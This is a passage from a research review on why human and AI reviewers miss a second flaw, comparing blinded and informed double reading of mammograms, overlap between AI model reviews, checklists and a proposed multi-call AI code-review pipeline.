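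Even a specific false alarm can do harm when the model must fix the code rather than judge it. In *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (2026), an analyser flagged a network setting that the task required. The models removed it in 79 of 83 cases, despite an instruction in the prompt to prioritise the task.

### Flaws that no note mentions

None of these studies measures whether a reviewer finds a second flaw that no note mentions. In the closest condition, Liu and Gao showed only true concerns about operations elsewhere in the function, away from the patch, so the notes left out the known flaw. Accuracy differed from the condition with no notes by 0 points for one of the two models tested and 1 point for the other.

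But the models gave a single verdict for each function, so a model that overlooked the known flaw could still get full credit by accepting the concern in the notes. The accuracy figure also combines vulnerable and patched functions, so a loss on one group could cancel a gain on the other.

A tool that omits a problem can reassure a reviewer even when everything it reports is true. In the test of outdated citations, Shah and colleagues removed some replacements from the record so that it showed only "no replacement recorded", which was true of the record. The judges could still compare the old and new documents themselves. The table shows how many of 24 outdated citations each judge caught.

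| Judge | Documents only | Documents and incomplete record |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 11 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 |

The answer format may explain some of the misses. In another version, the record listed the outdated documents as "in force", and the researchers let judges report a conflict between the record and the documents. Gemini reported a conflict for 14 of the 24 citations, so it had often noticed the problem. The other three judges rarely or never used the option.

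These citations were unflagged faults, but each was the only fault in its answer, so they weren't second flaws. The missing experiment would leave the password on line 150 of the file-storage program, vary only the note about line 40, and count how often the reviewer reports the password, whatever its verdict on the program.

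## Does a second reader who has not seen the first report catch more?

In a blinded reread, the second reader examines the work without seeing what the first one found, which can protect them from a misleading note or verdict. Breast screening programmes have compared blinded and informed second readers in large numbers of women. Most of the evidence on AI reviewers instead addresses the related questions of how much a second fresh review adds and whether it should come from another model.

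### Blinded and informed readers of mammograms

In several European countries, two people read every screening mammogram. Klompenhouwer, Voogd and colleagues (2015), in *Blinded double reading yields a higher programme sensitivity than non-blinded double reading*, studied 87,487 mammograms from the south of the Netherlands. The second reader knew the first reader's decision only in alternate months. The screening programme called back every woman whom either reader wanted to see again.

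English breast screening centres settle disagreements between the two readers by arbitration, in which a third reader or a group decides. Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues (2021), in *Optimising breast cancer screening reading*, analysed the records of 1,119,191 women from 43 of these centres. For about a third of the women, the computer system hid the first reader's decision from the second reader.

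| Result | Dutch, blinded | Dutch, informed | English, blinded | English, informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women called back | 3.3% | 2.8% | 4.0% | 4.2% |
| Women called back who had no cancer | 2.6% | 2.2% | 3.1% | 3.3% |
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 7.4 | 6.5 | 8.8 | 8.6 |
| Sensitivity | 83% | 76% | 82.4% | 82.6% |

Sensitivity here is the share of cancers found by screening, out of all those found by screening or in the following two years (Dutch study) or three years (English study). In the Dutch study, blinding raised sensitivity by about 7 percentage points (p = 0.01), although the difference in cancers found per 1,000 women was not significant by itself (p = 0.14). But it also led to 4.4 more call-backs per 1,000 women. In the English study, blinding made no clear difference to the number of cancers found and slightly reduced call-backs.

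The rules for settling disagreements help explain why call-backs moved in opposite directions. When the first English reader wanted to call back a woman at her first screening, an informed second reader agreed 74.7% of the time and a blinded one 69.8%. If the second reader agreed, the woman usually went straight to further tests, whereas arbitration might have cleared her. In the Dutch programme, one reader's vote was enough to call a woman back, so the second reader's agreement would have made no difference.

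The extra Dutch call-backs must therefore have come mainly from women whom the first reader had cleared, unless the first readers behaved differently in the blinded months. This suggests that Dutch second readers who knew the first reader's decision accepted some wrong clearances. English second readers showed no sign of doing so. Among women at their first screening whom the first reader had cleared, English second readers called back about 2.3%, whether or not they knew about the clearance.

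The Dutch comparison is better controlled than the English one, because the same programme used both methods in alternate months, while most English centres used only one. First readers in England also called back fewer women when the second reader was blinded (5.1% versus 5.3%), even though the second reader had not yet made a decision that could influence them. Centres that blind their readers may differ in other ways, such as experience.

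Neither study measured how often readers missed a second abnormality, because both counted women rather than lesions. If the first reader notices a tumour in the right breast but misses one in the left, the programme still calls the woman back and counts the case as a success.

The English records came from the CO-OPS trial, which tested reading order, not blinding. In *Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings*, Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues (2016) reasoned that if attention fades during a batch of mammograms, two readers who start at opposite ends will be least attentive on different women's mammograms. They randomly assigned batches covering 1,194,147 women to be read by both readers in the same order or in opposite orders.

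Readers found 5,272 cancers (0.88% of women) when the two read a batch in opposite orders and 5,212 (0.87%) when they read it in the same order. They called back 4.14% and 4.17% of women, respectively. All 46 centres used arbitration and only 16 blinded the second reader, but reversing the order made no difference in those 16 either. The premise that readers find fewer cancers later in a batch seems to have been wrong, since they found them at about the same rate throughout. They did call back fewer women as they went, from 6.4% at the start of a batch to 4.6% by the fortieth woman.

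### What the second reading costs

A second reader finds additional cancers even when the first reader is good. Coolen, Voogd and colleagues (2018), in *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading*, followed 99,013 Dutch screenings with two blinded readers and no arbitration. The first readers found 616 cancers and the second readers found another 82, an increase of 13%. The second readers also called back 530 more women who did not have cancer, or 6.5 for each additional cancer, compared with 3.8 per cancer for the first readers.

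Arbitration can remove this cost. In 33 English centres, according to *Double Reading in Breast Cancer Screening* (2018), the first reader wanted to call back 4.76% of 805,206 women, and at least one of the two readers wanted to call back 6.19%. Arbitration cut this to 4.08%, fewer than the first reader alone would have called back. Yet 627 of the 7,055 cancers found were ones that only the second reader had spotted. These tended to be smaller and less aggressive, so finding them early may matter less. (Software that reads the images independently could also take the second reader's place, as *Multi-vendor evaluation of artificial intelligence as an independent reader for double reading* suggests from a simulation.)

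Outside screening, the benefit of a second reader varies greatly. *Added value of double reading in diagnostic radiology* (Geijer and Geijer, 2018) reviewed 46 studies and found disagreement rates from 0.4% to 22%. The higher rates often came from specialists who reread a generalist's report, so part of the benefit came from the second reader's greater expertise.

One study in their review compared independent readers with readers who worked together. On 100 chest X-rays, a single reader detected 33% of lung cancers and correctly cleared 92% of the other images. Two independent readers, counting a cancer if either reported it, detected 46% and cleared 87%. Two readers who discussed the images and agreed on an answer detected 37% and cleared 92%. The readers who conferred missed most of the additional cancers that independent pairs detected, but avoided the additional false positives. All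 three arrangements distinguished cancer from other findings about equally well, with d′ values between 0.97 and 1.07.

Accident victims often have several injuries, so evidence from their scans is closer to the problem of second flaws. In another study that Geijer and Geijer include, a second radiologist reread whole-body CT scans of 177 patients without seeing the initial findings. The first reading had missed 157 injuries, mostly minor ones, in 85 of the patients. The second reader also missed injuries in 14 patients. The fresh reading recovered many missed injuries, but the study had no second reader who had seen the initial findings, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from blinding.

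### A second review by the same model or another

In Song's experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the 30 pieces of work and planted the 150 errors. The reviewers were OpenAI's GPT-5.4, two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5, and fresh sessions of Claude Opus 4.6. One review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together found 85 errors (56.7%), while two by Claude found 64 (42.7%), a difference of 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 7 to 22).

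This doesn't show that the second model helped because it was different. GPT-5.4 found 64 errors in a single review, as many as the two Claude reviews together, so it may just have been the better reviewer. On the 29 pieces where every session worked, two GPT-5.4 reviews found 52% of the errors and the mixed pair found 57%, but the difference was not significant. Claude's three rounds of reviews found 56, 37 and 29 errors, so every pair included a weak one.

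The data have other weaknesses. Song is the only author, and the records of the Claude reviews don't include the raw output needed to check them. Song excluded one round of self-reviews because 92% of its descriptions appeared word for word in the script that had written the files. An automatic matcher determined which errors each review had found, and it could count an error as found if the line number was right, even if the reviewer had described the wrong problem. It also compared keywords with Korean descriptions, but 20 of Claude's 30 first-round reviews were in English, so it may have undercounted the errors Claude found.

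Song also tried the comparison on older public data, in which models had judged whether 900 answers contained errors. When Claude 3 Opus made the second judgment, instead of the first model judging again, the share of faulty answers caught rose by only 0.5 percentage points (confidence interval −1.2 to 2.2). These were yes-or-no judgments, so they provide little evidence about whether a second model would find different flaws in the same answer.

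The closest thing to an informed second reader in the main experiment was Claude checking the work again from the beginning in the same conversation, with its first review still in view. The two passes together found 53 errors (35%). Pairs of fresh Claude reviews found between 45 and 64, so the experiment gives no clear evidence that a blinded reread by the same model beats an informed one. The conversation also contained Claude's original work on the piece, which a fresh session did not see.

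Each additional review also adds complaints that match no planted error. Claude's sessions produced about 3.6 of these per piece of work, and the other models' sessions about 3.8. A mixed pair would return about seven per piece, or fewer if their complaints overlapped, alongside at most five planted errors. Some may have pointed to real errors that nobody had planted. But a different model also brings its own kind of false positive. By Song's rough keyword count, 136 of the other models' 1,995 unmatched findings were claims that a Claude-specific feature or tool did not exist.

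### How overlap limits the gain

The value of a second review depends on how many flaws each review finds and how many they have in common. The Jaccard index, J, measures this overlap by dividing the number of flaws that both reviews found by the number that at least one found. If each review finds a share r of the flaws and together they find a share u, the part they have in common is J × u. Adding the two reviews counts this part twice, so

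u = 2r − J × u, which gives u = 2r ÷ (1 + J).

If the two reviews find different shares of the flaws, the sum of those shares replaces 2r. For Song's mixed pair, the reviews found 56 and 64 errors, with 35 in common, so J is 35 ÷ 85, or 41%. The table shows the formula's results when each review finds 40% of the flaws, the average for that pair.

| Overlap | J | Found by at least one review |
|---|---|---|
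| Independent misses | 0.25 | 64% |
| Claude and GPT-5.4 | 0.41 | 57% |
| Two Claude reviews | 0.52 | 53% |
| Identical reviews | 1 | 40% |

Reducing the overlap from 52% to 41% adds about 4 points. The other 10 points of Song's 14-point gap came from the lower yield of the Claude reviews. Even the 4 points may be an overestimate, because the two overlap figures were calculated differently. The 52% is an average over pairs of sessions on the same piece of work. On that measure, the overlap between Claude and GPT-5.4 was 46%, which would make the gain about 2 points.

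J is only useful alongside the number of flaws that each review found. A low J is not always a good sign, because a short list of flaws can't contain much of a longer one. The lightweight Gemini model overlapped with Claude by only 37%, but it also found fewer errors than any other reviewer. Strong reviewers must overlap a lot, because if two reviews each find 90% of the flaws, at least 80% of the flaws appear in both.

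### Why copies of a model share misses

Two fresh sessions of a model use the same weights and differ only because the model picks its words partly at random. If one session is unlikely to notice a flaw, the next is just as unlikely to notice it.

Suppose a model has a 70% chance of finding each of the easier flaws in a program and a 10% chance of finding each of the harder ones, with equal numbers of both. A single review finds 40% on average. Two reviews find 91% of the easier flaws but only 19% of the harder ones, or 55% overall, compared with the 64% that independent misses would give. In general, if p is the model's chance of finding a given flaw and r is its average,

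share found by two copies = 2r − r² − Var(p),

where Var(p) is the variance of p, a measure of how much it differs from flaw to flaw. For two different models with the same average, the covariance between their chances replaces the variance. The covariance is smaller if one model tends to notice what the other overlooks, but it will usually be positive because some flaws are hard for everyone.

Human readers also miss some of the same things. Geijer and Geijer summarise a study of 457 lung nodules in which one radiologist found 64%, two found 79% and three found 87%. If their misses had been independent, two would have found 87% and three would have found 95%.

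Using a model from another company reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. In Song's experiment, Claude and GPT-5.4 both missed 65 errors, compared with about 54 expected if their misses were independent. Adding a third model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, raised the share of errors found only from 56.7% to 58.0%. Song also cites Elliot Kim and colleagues (2025), who analyzed more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice tests, two models that both answered wrongly chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models had more errors in common, so using better models as reviewers may not make their errors more independent.

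Blinding also can't remove the influence of a flaw that is still in the program, so it protects against anchoring on the first report but not against satisfaction of search. In the file-storage example, the missing bounds check lowered the chance of reporting the password from 80% to 60%, and a fresh session would come across the same missing check. Two fresh sessions would have an 84% chance of reporting the password at least once, but only because the model gets another try. Without the missing bounds check, the chance would be 96%.

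### Eight readings and twenty readings

*What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (Dong, 2026) measured how many faults repeated fresh readings can catch. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote short Python functions, and the auditor, GPT-5.6 Terra, decided whether each had a fault serious enough to block it. The sample included 110 faulty functions and 150 correct ones. The faulty functions had passed the tests that the auditor could see but failed hidden ones, so the obvious mistakes were already gone.

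One reading caught 10.7% of the faulty functions, and eight readings together caught 30.0%. If the misses had been independent, eight readings would have caught about 60%. The gains shrank with more readings, but the eighth still added 1.9 points.

Dong repeated the exercise with scientific code and also pooled 20 readings of the general code by models from three families. In all cases, one objection in any reading was enough to flag a function.

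| Code and readings | Faulty functions flagged | Correct functions flagged |
|---|---|---|
| General code, eight readings | 30.0% | 16.0% |
| General code, 20 readings from three model families | 48.2% | 36.0% |
| Scientific code, one reading | 61.7% | 19.8% |
| Scientific code, eight readings | 72.8% | 36.0% |

On scientific code, seven more readings raised the detection rate by 11 percentage points and the false positive rate by 16. Suppose 100 of 1,000 functions are faulty. One reading would flag 62 of them along with 178 correct functions, and eight readings would flag 73 along with 324. For each additional fault found, there would be about 13 more false positives. The true number may be lower, because some of the code that passed the benchmark's tests departed from its instructions.

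Using a better model may help more than adding extra readings. When GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Terra each read the general code four times, Astra caught 11.5 percentage points more of the faulty functions, with almost the same share of false positives. Extra readings help least when a model's verdicts hardly vary. When Dong ran another Claude model at temperature 0, which removes most of the randomness from its choice of words, its verdict changed between readings for only 3 of the 110 faulty functions.

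The first three model families missed 57 of the faulty functions in every reading. Two models that examined these cases agreed that for 44 of them, the written instructions didn't settle what the function should have done. A second reviewer can't reliably find such a fault, whether or not it has seen the first report, because the information needed to recognise the fault is missing. One of the two models had also run the study, so the count of 44 needs an independent check.

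Dong counted a function as caught whatever the objection was, so the study measures missed faulty functions and not missed second flaws.

### Nine rounds of audits and repairs

In practice, people often fix what the first review found before asking for another. *Iterative Audit Convergence in LLM-Managed Multi-Agent Systems* (Calboreanu, 2026) describes a company that did this with about 7,150 lines of written instructions for a group of AI agents. Claude agents checked the eight files for inconsistencies, and the company made corrections after each round. The nine rounds found 15, 8, 12, 2, 8, 1, 4, 1 and 0 defects, so the first round found only 15 of the 51.

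But the agents' method changed between rounds. In the first two, each agent read one file at a time, and agents did not read all eight together until the sixth. In the eighth, an agent found that one file called a value "priority_score" while another expected "fix_priority", a mismatch undetectable from either file alone. Agents found all five mismatches of this kind in round four or later, after they had started comparing files. Some corrections may also have introduced or exposed new inconsistencies. Calboreanu did not test whether one thorough review of all eight files would have found the same defects.

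The empty ninth round is weak evidence that nothing remained. A review with a 40% chance of finding a particular flaw will miss it 60% of the time, and two such reviews will both miss it 36% of the time. Calboreanu recommends stopping only after two consecutive rounds without findings. That is safer, but if the same model does both rounds, it can still miss a flaw it rarely recognises.

A smaller test shows the difference between occasional misses and persistent ones. Calboreanu planted five defects in a 114-line set of instructions and had models from four companies review it three times each. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro found all five every time. Claude Opus 4.8 missed one defect in one of its three reviews, so another review by the same model would probably have caught it. Grok 4.3 missed an outdated reference in all three of its reviews. More Grok reviews might never have found it, but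 one review by any of the other models would have, since they found it every time. Five defects are too few to estimate how often such gaps occur.

The main audit differed from a blinded reread because most of the defects found in the first round had been repaired before the second, so they were no longer there to distract the agent. If flaws found earlier do make a model overlook others, repairing them should help in a way that a fresh reading alone cannot. Testing this would require two groups of fresh reviewers with the same instructions and the same set of files, one group reading the repaired versions and the other the originals.

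## Do checklists and instructions to keep looking help?

A second reading takes about as long as the first, so researchers have also tried to make a single reader more thorough. According to Adamo and colleagues, Tuddenham wanted radiologists to search each film in a fixed order, such as left to right, and to learn the habit from an automatic scanning device. Checklists are a later version of the same idea, but they brought radiologists no clear benefit in the two trials that tested them against satisfaction of search. As late as January 2026, Chotai and colleagues recommended checklists for this problem, along with a deliberate second search once the reader has evaluated the main finding.

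### Two trials with radiologists

The first trial followed a surprising result from a 2000 experiment in which observers described aloud what they were looking at. Berbaum and colleagues found that adding a nodule did not reduce the area under the ROC curve for other abnormalities, and they suspected that the observers had made up informal checklists to help them talk. *Can a Checklist Reduce SOS Errors in Chest Radiography?* (Berbaum, Franken and colleagues, 2006) therefore tested a formal checklist with 20 radiologists. They read 57 chest films with and without an added nodule, and 30 of the films also had native abnormalities. The checklist began with an overall impression of the image and then the lungs, according to AuntMinnie's *A checklist*, and its order followed radiologists' most common search patterns.

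The nodule caused no detectable loss of accuracy when observers used the checklist. But their average area under the curve was only 0.68, compared with 0.75 for the observers who had talked through the same films (p < 0.001). Berbaum and colleagues concluded that the evidence did not justify recommending a checklist. AuntMinnie quotes a stronger statement from the paper, that a checklist "fails to prevent the SOS effect," which is hard to reconcile with finding no such effect.

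The gap between 0.68 and 0.75 doesn't prove that the checklist did harm, because it compares two different groups of readers, and neither read the films in the ordinary way. Talking may have helped, or the first group may have been more skilled. Still, the checklist seems to have interfered with reading, since readers had to turn away from the image to use it, and 18 of the 20 found it tedious and time-consuming. The half who said they would consider using a checklist had a smaller area under the curve than the rest (0.64 versus 0.71) and a larger satisfaction-of-search effect, perhaps because weaker readers were more open to help.

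Berbaum, Krupinski and colleagues (2016), in *The Influence of a Vocalized Checklist on Detection of Multiple Abnormalities*, used a spoken checklist so that readers could keep their eyes on the image. Twenty radiologists read 64 digital chest images with and without a nodule. Even with the checklist, the nodule made them much more reluctant to report other abnormalities (p < 0.001), as it had in the researchers' earlier digital experiment without a checklist.

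This result fits the evidence that radiologists have usually looked at the abnormalities they fail to report. A checklist can remind a radiologist to look at the ribs, but if finding a nodule has made them stricter about what to report, they may still leave out a fracture they are unsure about. However, every reader in both trials used the checklist, so neither trial can rule out a modest benefit over reading without one.

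Other aids have not clearly helped either. Adamo and colleagues describe a study in which injected contrast dye increased these misses, possibly because the highlighted areas drew attention away from the rest of the image. They also cite a study in which computer-aided detection made no difference, and another that may be an exception.

### Checklists for less experienced readers

Checklists have helped students more. Kok, Abed and Robben (2017), in *Does the Use of a Checklist Help Medical Students*, randomly assigned 40 medical students to read 18 chest radiographs with or without a checklist. The checklist listed body parts alongside common pitfalls and often-missed diagnoses. On the 13 images with several abnormalities, students found 50.1% of the abnormalities with the checklist and 41.9% without it (p = 0.04), a gain of about three abnormalities across the set.

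These figures include the first abnormality students found on each image, so they don't show that the checklist helped them find the second. The gain on images with one abnormality was only 2.5 points, but there were three such images. Both groups wrongly reported abnormalities in most of their readings of normal images, and students with the checklist didn't report more than those without it. But the test included only two normal images, so it could easily have missed a difference.

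Kok and colleagues had expected students to benefit from a checklist because, unlike radiologists, they have no automatic mental checklist. But some students worried that an incomplete list could mislead them. For example, a reader who sees "rib fractures" on the list might check for fractures and forget other rib diseases.

Checklists may work partly because people have to answer every item. In an experiment in *Visual search errors are persistent in a laboratory analog*, people searched for objects from categories such as fruit and furniture. They missed about 18% of the objects when they had to complete a checklist with six separate responses, compared with 30% or more in the earlier experiments. They could recognise nearly all of the objects, since they were right 98% of the time when the researchers directed their attention to a single one. But the checklist made searches much longer.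 Adamo and colleagues also classify this as a single-target task, so the result doesn't extend directly to second targets.

People who check radiotherapy plans also did better with a list. In *Development and validation of a checklist*, eight physicists found 27 of 40 errors without a checklist and then 35 of 40 with one (p = 0.02). They always used the checklist second, so practice may explain some of the gain. Among 14 residents tested in separate groups, those without the checklist found 53% of errors and those with it found 70%, but the difference was not statistically significant. Again, the researchers counted all errors together and did not count second errors separately.

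### Report templates

A structured report template works as a checklist because it has a heading or question for each thing the radiologist should describe. Powell, Silberzweig and colleagues (*Checklists May Be Safe, But They Don't Teach*, 2012) introduced one for facial CT scans at two training programmes. They counted a miss when a senior doctor had to add an important finding to a resident's report.

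At the programme that required the template, the share of scans with a miss rose from 15.7% of 813 scans in the year before to 27.2% of 404 scans in the six months after. At the other programme, residents used the template for only 2.7% of reports, and the rise from 16.5% to 20.6% was not significant. Half of the 18 residents surveyed said the template hindered their search.

The template may not have caused the whole increase. Residents at the first programme ignored it in 62 reports, and 21% of those had misses, above the earlier 15.7%. But 62 reports are too few to tell whether the miss rate had risen in reports written without the template. Different residents may also have been on duty before and after the change.

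A much smaller study, reported by Radiology Business, points the other way. Over two months, senior staff revised 2 of 17 reports written with a template and 10 of 41 written without one. If they had revised two more of the template reports, the rates would have been almost equal.

Templates make reports more complete. In *Structured Reporting in Neuroradiology*, a study of patients with newly diagnosed brain tumours, many free-style reports left out items that the template covered. But the expert using the template missed a second type of tumour, a bulging artery and a small stroke, even though the form had questions about tumours, blood vessels and the scan signal that reveals a recent stroke. Because these patients already had a tumour, the misses resemble second-target misses. The study did not include a comparison with the same scans without the main tumour, so the tumour's effect on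 the misses is unknown.

### Looking everywhere

Radiology textbooks recommend systematic viewing, which means inspecting parts of the body in a fixed order so that none is left out. Kok, Jarodzka and colleagues tested this with 75 second-year medical students in *Systematic viewing in radiology* (2015). One group learned to follow a fixed order from the windpipe to the bones. Another learned to divide the image into nine squares and inspect every one, in any order. The third learned to look at whatever attracted their attention. The students then read 22 chest radiographs, 19 of which had more than one abnormality, while a camera tracked their eyes.

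| Training | Image covered | Abnormalities found | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whatever attracts attention | 60% | 47% | 47 seconds |
| Every square | 67% | 39% | 51 seconds |
| Fixed order | 65% | 45% | 60 seconds |

The students who had learned to inspect every square looked at more of the image but found significantly fewer abnormalities than those who followed their attention. Kok and colleagues suggest that the squares, which ignore the anatomy, distracted students from the main task. The fixed order did not significantly change detection compared with following attention. Across all students, how much of the image they covered was not significantly related to the share of abnormalities they found.

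In a separate experiment, experienced radiologists viewed normal images in a more consistent order than students but looked at less of each image (50% compared with 63%). They may have been systematic because they knew what to look for. If so, teaching students the same order wouldn't give them that skill. A later review, *Analysis of Perceptual Expertise in Radiology*, also concludes that evidence for systematic viewing "is wanting."

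The 2015 experiment counted all abnormalities, so it can't show whether any of the training kept people from missing second ones, but it does show that making people look in more places is not enough. Kok and colleagues cite an eye-tracking study in which radiologists had often looked at abnormalities for up to five seconds without reporting them.

They suggest that students check their conclusions systematically instead of searching systematically. This advice comes partly from research on electrocardiograms, recordings of the heart's electrical activity, in which students improved when they reanalysed the recording after making a first diagnosis. In a related study of heart and lung diagnosis, a checklist improved accuracy only if people could re-examine the evidence. A checklist may therefore be more useful after a free search than during one, provided the reader looks again instead of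 ticking off items from memory.

### Ending the search and starting again

The most successful remedy in the laboratory gives people a separate search for the second target instead of asking them to keep looking. Cain and colleagues ended the search as soon as someone found the first of two targets. A few displays later, they showed the same display without the found target, as a new trial. According to Adamo and colleagues, people then found the remaining target as often as they found one that had been alone from the start.

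In an ordinary two-target experiment, people already know there may be another target, and they still miss it. Telling them to keep looking doesn't remove the first target from the screen, where they may look back at it, or from their working memory. They also still choose when to stop, having already found one target. In the split search, people begin the second search with nothing found, so they have to decide afresh how long to continue.

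Removing the found target is probably only part of the remedy. When Cain and Mitroff made found targets disappear during an ongoing search, people missed fewer of the remaining targets but still missed some. The break may have cleared the first target from memory, or the fresh start may have made people willing to search again. Even together, the two experiments can't distinguish between these explanations.

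The method is hard to apply in a hospital. Researchers can delete a letter from a screen without leaving a trace, but a radiologist can't remove a tumour from a film. Adamo and colleagues suggest covering abnormalities once the reader has marked them, but this would need testing because the cover could hide something else. Every image with one finding would also need another search, and most of these searches would find nothing if second abnormalities are rare.

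A program is easier to change, because a programmer can repair the first flaw and then have a fresh session read the new version. Asking the same session to "look for more flaws" leaves both the flaw and the reviewer's discussion of it in place. Cain and colleagues tested only people, so their result is a reason to try the method on AI reviewers but not evidence that it works for them.

### Checklists in AI review

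Liu and Gao ran a small pilot before their main study of true and false analyser notes. DeepSeek-chat audited 30 pairs of vulnerable and patched C or C++ functions, and a pair counted as correct only if the model judged both versions correctly. In the checklist condition, the prompt listed the analyser's facts as obligations, and the model had to show that the code met each one.

| Prompt | Correct pairs out of 30 |
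|---|---|
| Code only | 10 |
| Code with the analyser's facts | 11 |
| The same facts as a checklist | 5–6 |
| A request to revisit the verdict in light of the analyser's concerns | 9 |

The checklist made the results worse because the model called more functions safe after working through the items. Asking the model to look again did not help either. The model changed seven verdicts, and five of those changes turned a correctly cleared function into a false alarm.

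Liu and Gao found that the model's statements about particular lines of code were almost always correct, and that its errors were omissions and poor judgements. In a related test with Python programs, they checked 337 of its claims about program structure and found none that were wrong. A list of facts the model could already see therefore had little to correct.

The pilot is too small to give a reliable estimate of the harm, and it tested only one model. It also didn't measure whether the model missed second flaws, because the model gave one verdict per function. But such a list could lead a model to miss one. In the file-storage program, the analyser's list of risky operations would include the copy on line 40 but not the password on line 150, because the analyser doesn't count storing a password as a risky operation. After someone had repaired line 40, a model could check every item correctly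 and still call the program safe.

A more specific instruction worked better in a test of AI referees for scientific papers. For *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, Alharbi (2026) planted 145 errors in 55 machine-learning manuscripts, such as a number in the abstract that contradicted the results. Two older open models, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large, reviewed the manuscripts with an ordinary prompt and with one that told them to verify the paper's claims. Detection rose from 12.1% with the ordinary prompt to 22.2% with the other. An error counted as detected only if the review identified where it was and what was wrong.

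The verification prompt listed specific comparisons for the models to make: numbers in the abstract against the results and tables, and descriptions of figures against the figures themselves. Many of the planted errors were contradictions between these parts, so the prompt was well suited to the test. The gain might be smaller for kinds of errors the prompt didn't cover.

Alharbi's experiment also can't show whether the verification prompt made the models complain more about sound work, because they reviewed unaltered manuscripts only with the ordinary prompt. The altered manuscripts averaged 2.6 planted errors each, so the improvement amounts to about one more error caught for every four manuscripts. If the prompt also added one false complaint per manuscript, the models would make about four new false complaints for each additional error caught.

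### What does finishing the list mean?

These results suggest a distinction between lists of places to examine, such as every function in a program or every table in a paper, and lists that decide the verdict, so that a program counts as safe if it passes every item. Alharbi's prompt was closer to the first kind, because it specified which parts the models should compare and left the conclusion open. Liu and Gao's checklist seems to have worked like the second.

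A list of places to check can at least be complete, because a program has a fixed number of functions, but nobody can list every possible flaw. Chen and colleagues gave models a checkbox for each of the 15 words in their test, so a model that answered every one had considered all the possible answers. A model that completes a security checklist with 15 types of flaw could still miss a type that isn't listed.

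However, a reviewer can complete every check and still miss flaws. The students who inspected every square of the image found fewer abnormalities, and the expert with the brain-tumour template missed a bulging artery even though the template included a question about blood vessels. A reviewer may look in the right place without recognising the flaw, or give a routine answer just to complete the item.

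A checklist can also raise recall overall while making unlisted flaws harder to find. Suppose a reviewer normally finds half of all flaws, and a checklist covers 60% of them. If the list raises detection of the covered flaws to 70% but lowers detection of the others to 25%, total recall is

0.6 × 70% + 0.4 × 25% = 52%.

The checklist would seem slightly helpful even though the reviewer finds half as many unlisted flaws as before. An experiment therefore has to report recall separately for listed and unlisted flaws.

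The distinction between the two kinds of list is still a hypothesis. Alharbi's experiment and the Liu and Gao pilot used different models, tasks and measures, and neither changed only what finishing the list meant. A direct test would give two groups of reviewers the same list of memory operations for the file-storage program. One group's instructions would say that a program that passes every item is safe. The other group would have to answer every item and then report any other flaw they could find. If the second group reported the password more often, without more false positives on a version with both flaws repaired, then what reviewers are told a finished list means would be part of the problem. If both groups missed it equally often, and more often than reviewers with no list, the list itself would probably be narrowing the search.

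## How should an AI review pipeline be arranged and tested?

The evidence favours three steps in order. The reviewer first reads the work before seeing anyone else's flags, then a separate call checks the claims, and finally a fresh session rereads the work once the known flaws are gone. Nobody has tested the whole sequence. The table shows which steps researchers have tested and how many model calls each one needs per program.

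| Step | Calls | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Read without flags | 1 | Models, on development data only |
| Save the findings | 0 | Untested by itself |
| Reveal the flags to the same reader | 1 | Models, on development data only |
| Check each claim in a separate call | 1 | Models, with a clear gain for one of two |
| Repair the flaws found, then reread in a fresh session | 2 | People only, in searches for letters |
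| Check the new findings and merge the lists | 1 | Models, but not for second flaws |

### Six calls for one program

Suppose a static analyser has examined the file-storage program and left two notes, both wrong. According to the first, line 38 checks the length of the file name. According to the second, line 90 lacks a check, although the check is on line 88. The analyser doesn't look for passwords.

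The first call gives a fresh session the program and its requirements but not the notes. The session reports the missing bounds check on line 40 and misses the password on line 150. An ordinary script then saves the session's findings outside the conversation.

The second call gives the same session the notes and requests any additions. The script keeps the saved list, so the session can't delete anything from it. This protects against a judge reaching the right conclusion and then abandoning it, in this case after reading in a note that line 38 already does the check.

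The third call goes to a new session, which receives the code and every claim the analyser and the reader have made so far. In Liu and Gao's version, the model has to quote the line that decides each claim and mark the claim as confirmed, refuted or unclear. Here, the model confirms the reader's finding and refutes both notes.

In the fourth call, a model repairs line 40 in a temporary copy. In the fifth, a new session that has seen neither the notes nor the first list reads the copy and reports the password. The repair has added a line, which moves the password to line 151, so the sixth call checks the new finding against the original program. This check also screens out any flaw the repair introduced. A script can then merge the lists.

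Some evidence supports using a fresh session for the fifth call. In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) had Claude review its own work twice in the conversation that had produced it, with the first review still visible. The second review had an F1 score of 21.7%, compared with 28.6% for a single review in a fresh session. A single review in the original conversation scored 27.1%, which was not reliably worse than the fresh one, so reviewing again with the first review visible may be more of a problem than reviewing in the original conversation.

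How much the repair helps depends on whether the first flaw hides the second. In the earlier example, a second fresh session raised the chance of reporting the password from 60% to 84%. If that session read the repaired copy instead, the chance would be 92%. Both gains would be smaller in practice, because copies of a model miss many of the same flaws. If the missing bounds check doesn't make the password harder to find, repairing it uses an extra call and gains nothing over an ordinary reread.

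One result counts against the proposed order. When Liu and Gao combined an unaided first reading with checked notes, detection under false assurances improved less than half as much as with checked notes alone. But their models returned one verdict per function, so the test couldn't show whether reading first helps a reviewer find flaws that no note mentions. If a pipeline needs only a verdict, the evidence better supports checking the notes without an unaided reading.

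### How existing systems pass findings along

According to Anthropic's announcement, *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*, the agents in its code reviewer search in parallel, so they can't start from one another's finished lists. The parallel search and the separate check on the agents' findings resemble the first and fourth steps in the table. Each agent looks for its own class of problem, so one assigned to leaked passwords would have no reason to stop after finding a missing bounds check, though it would still read the faulty line.

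After Anthropic introduced the system, the share of the company's code changes that received substantive comments rose from 16% to 54%. These percentages count changes with comments, so they don't measure how often the system finds one flaw and misses another. Cloudflare's coordinator, by contrast, receives its own last review.

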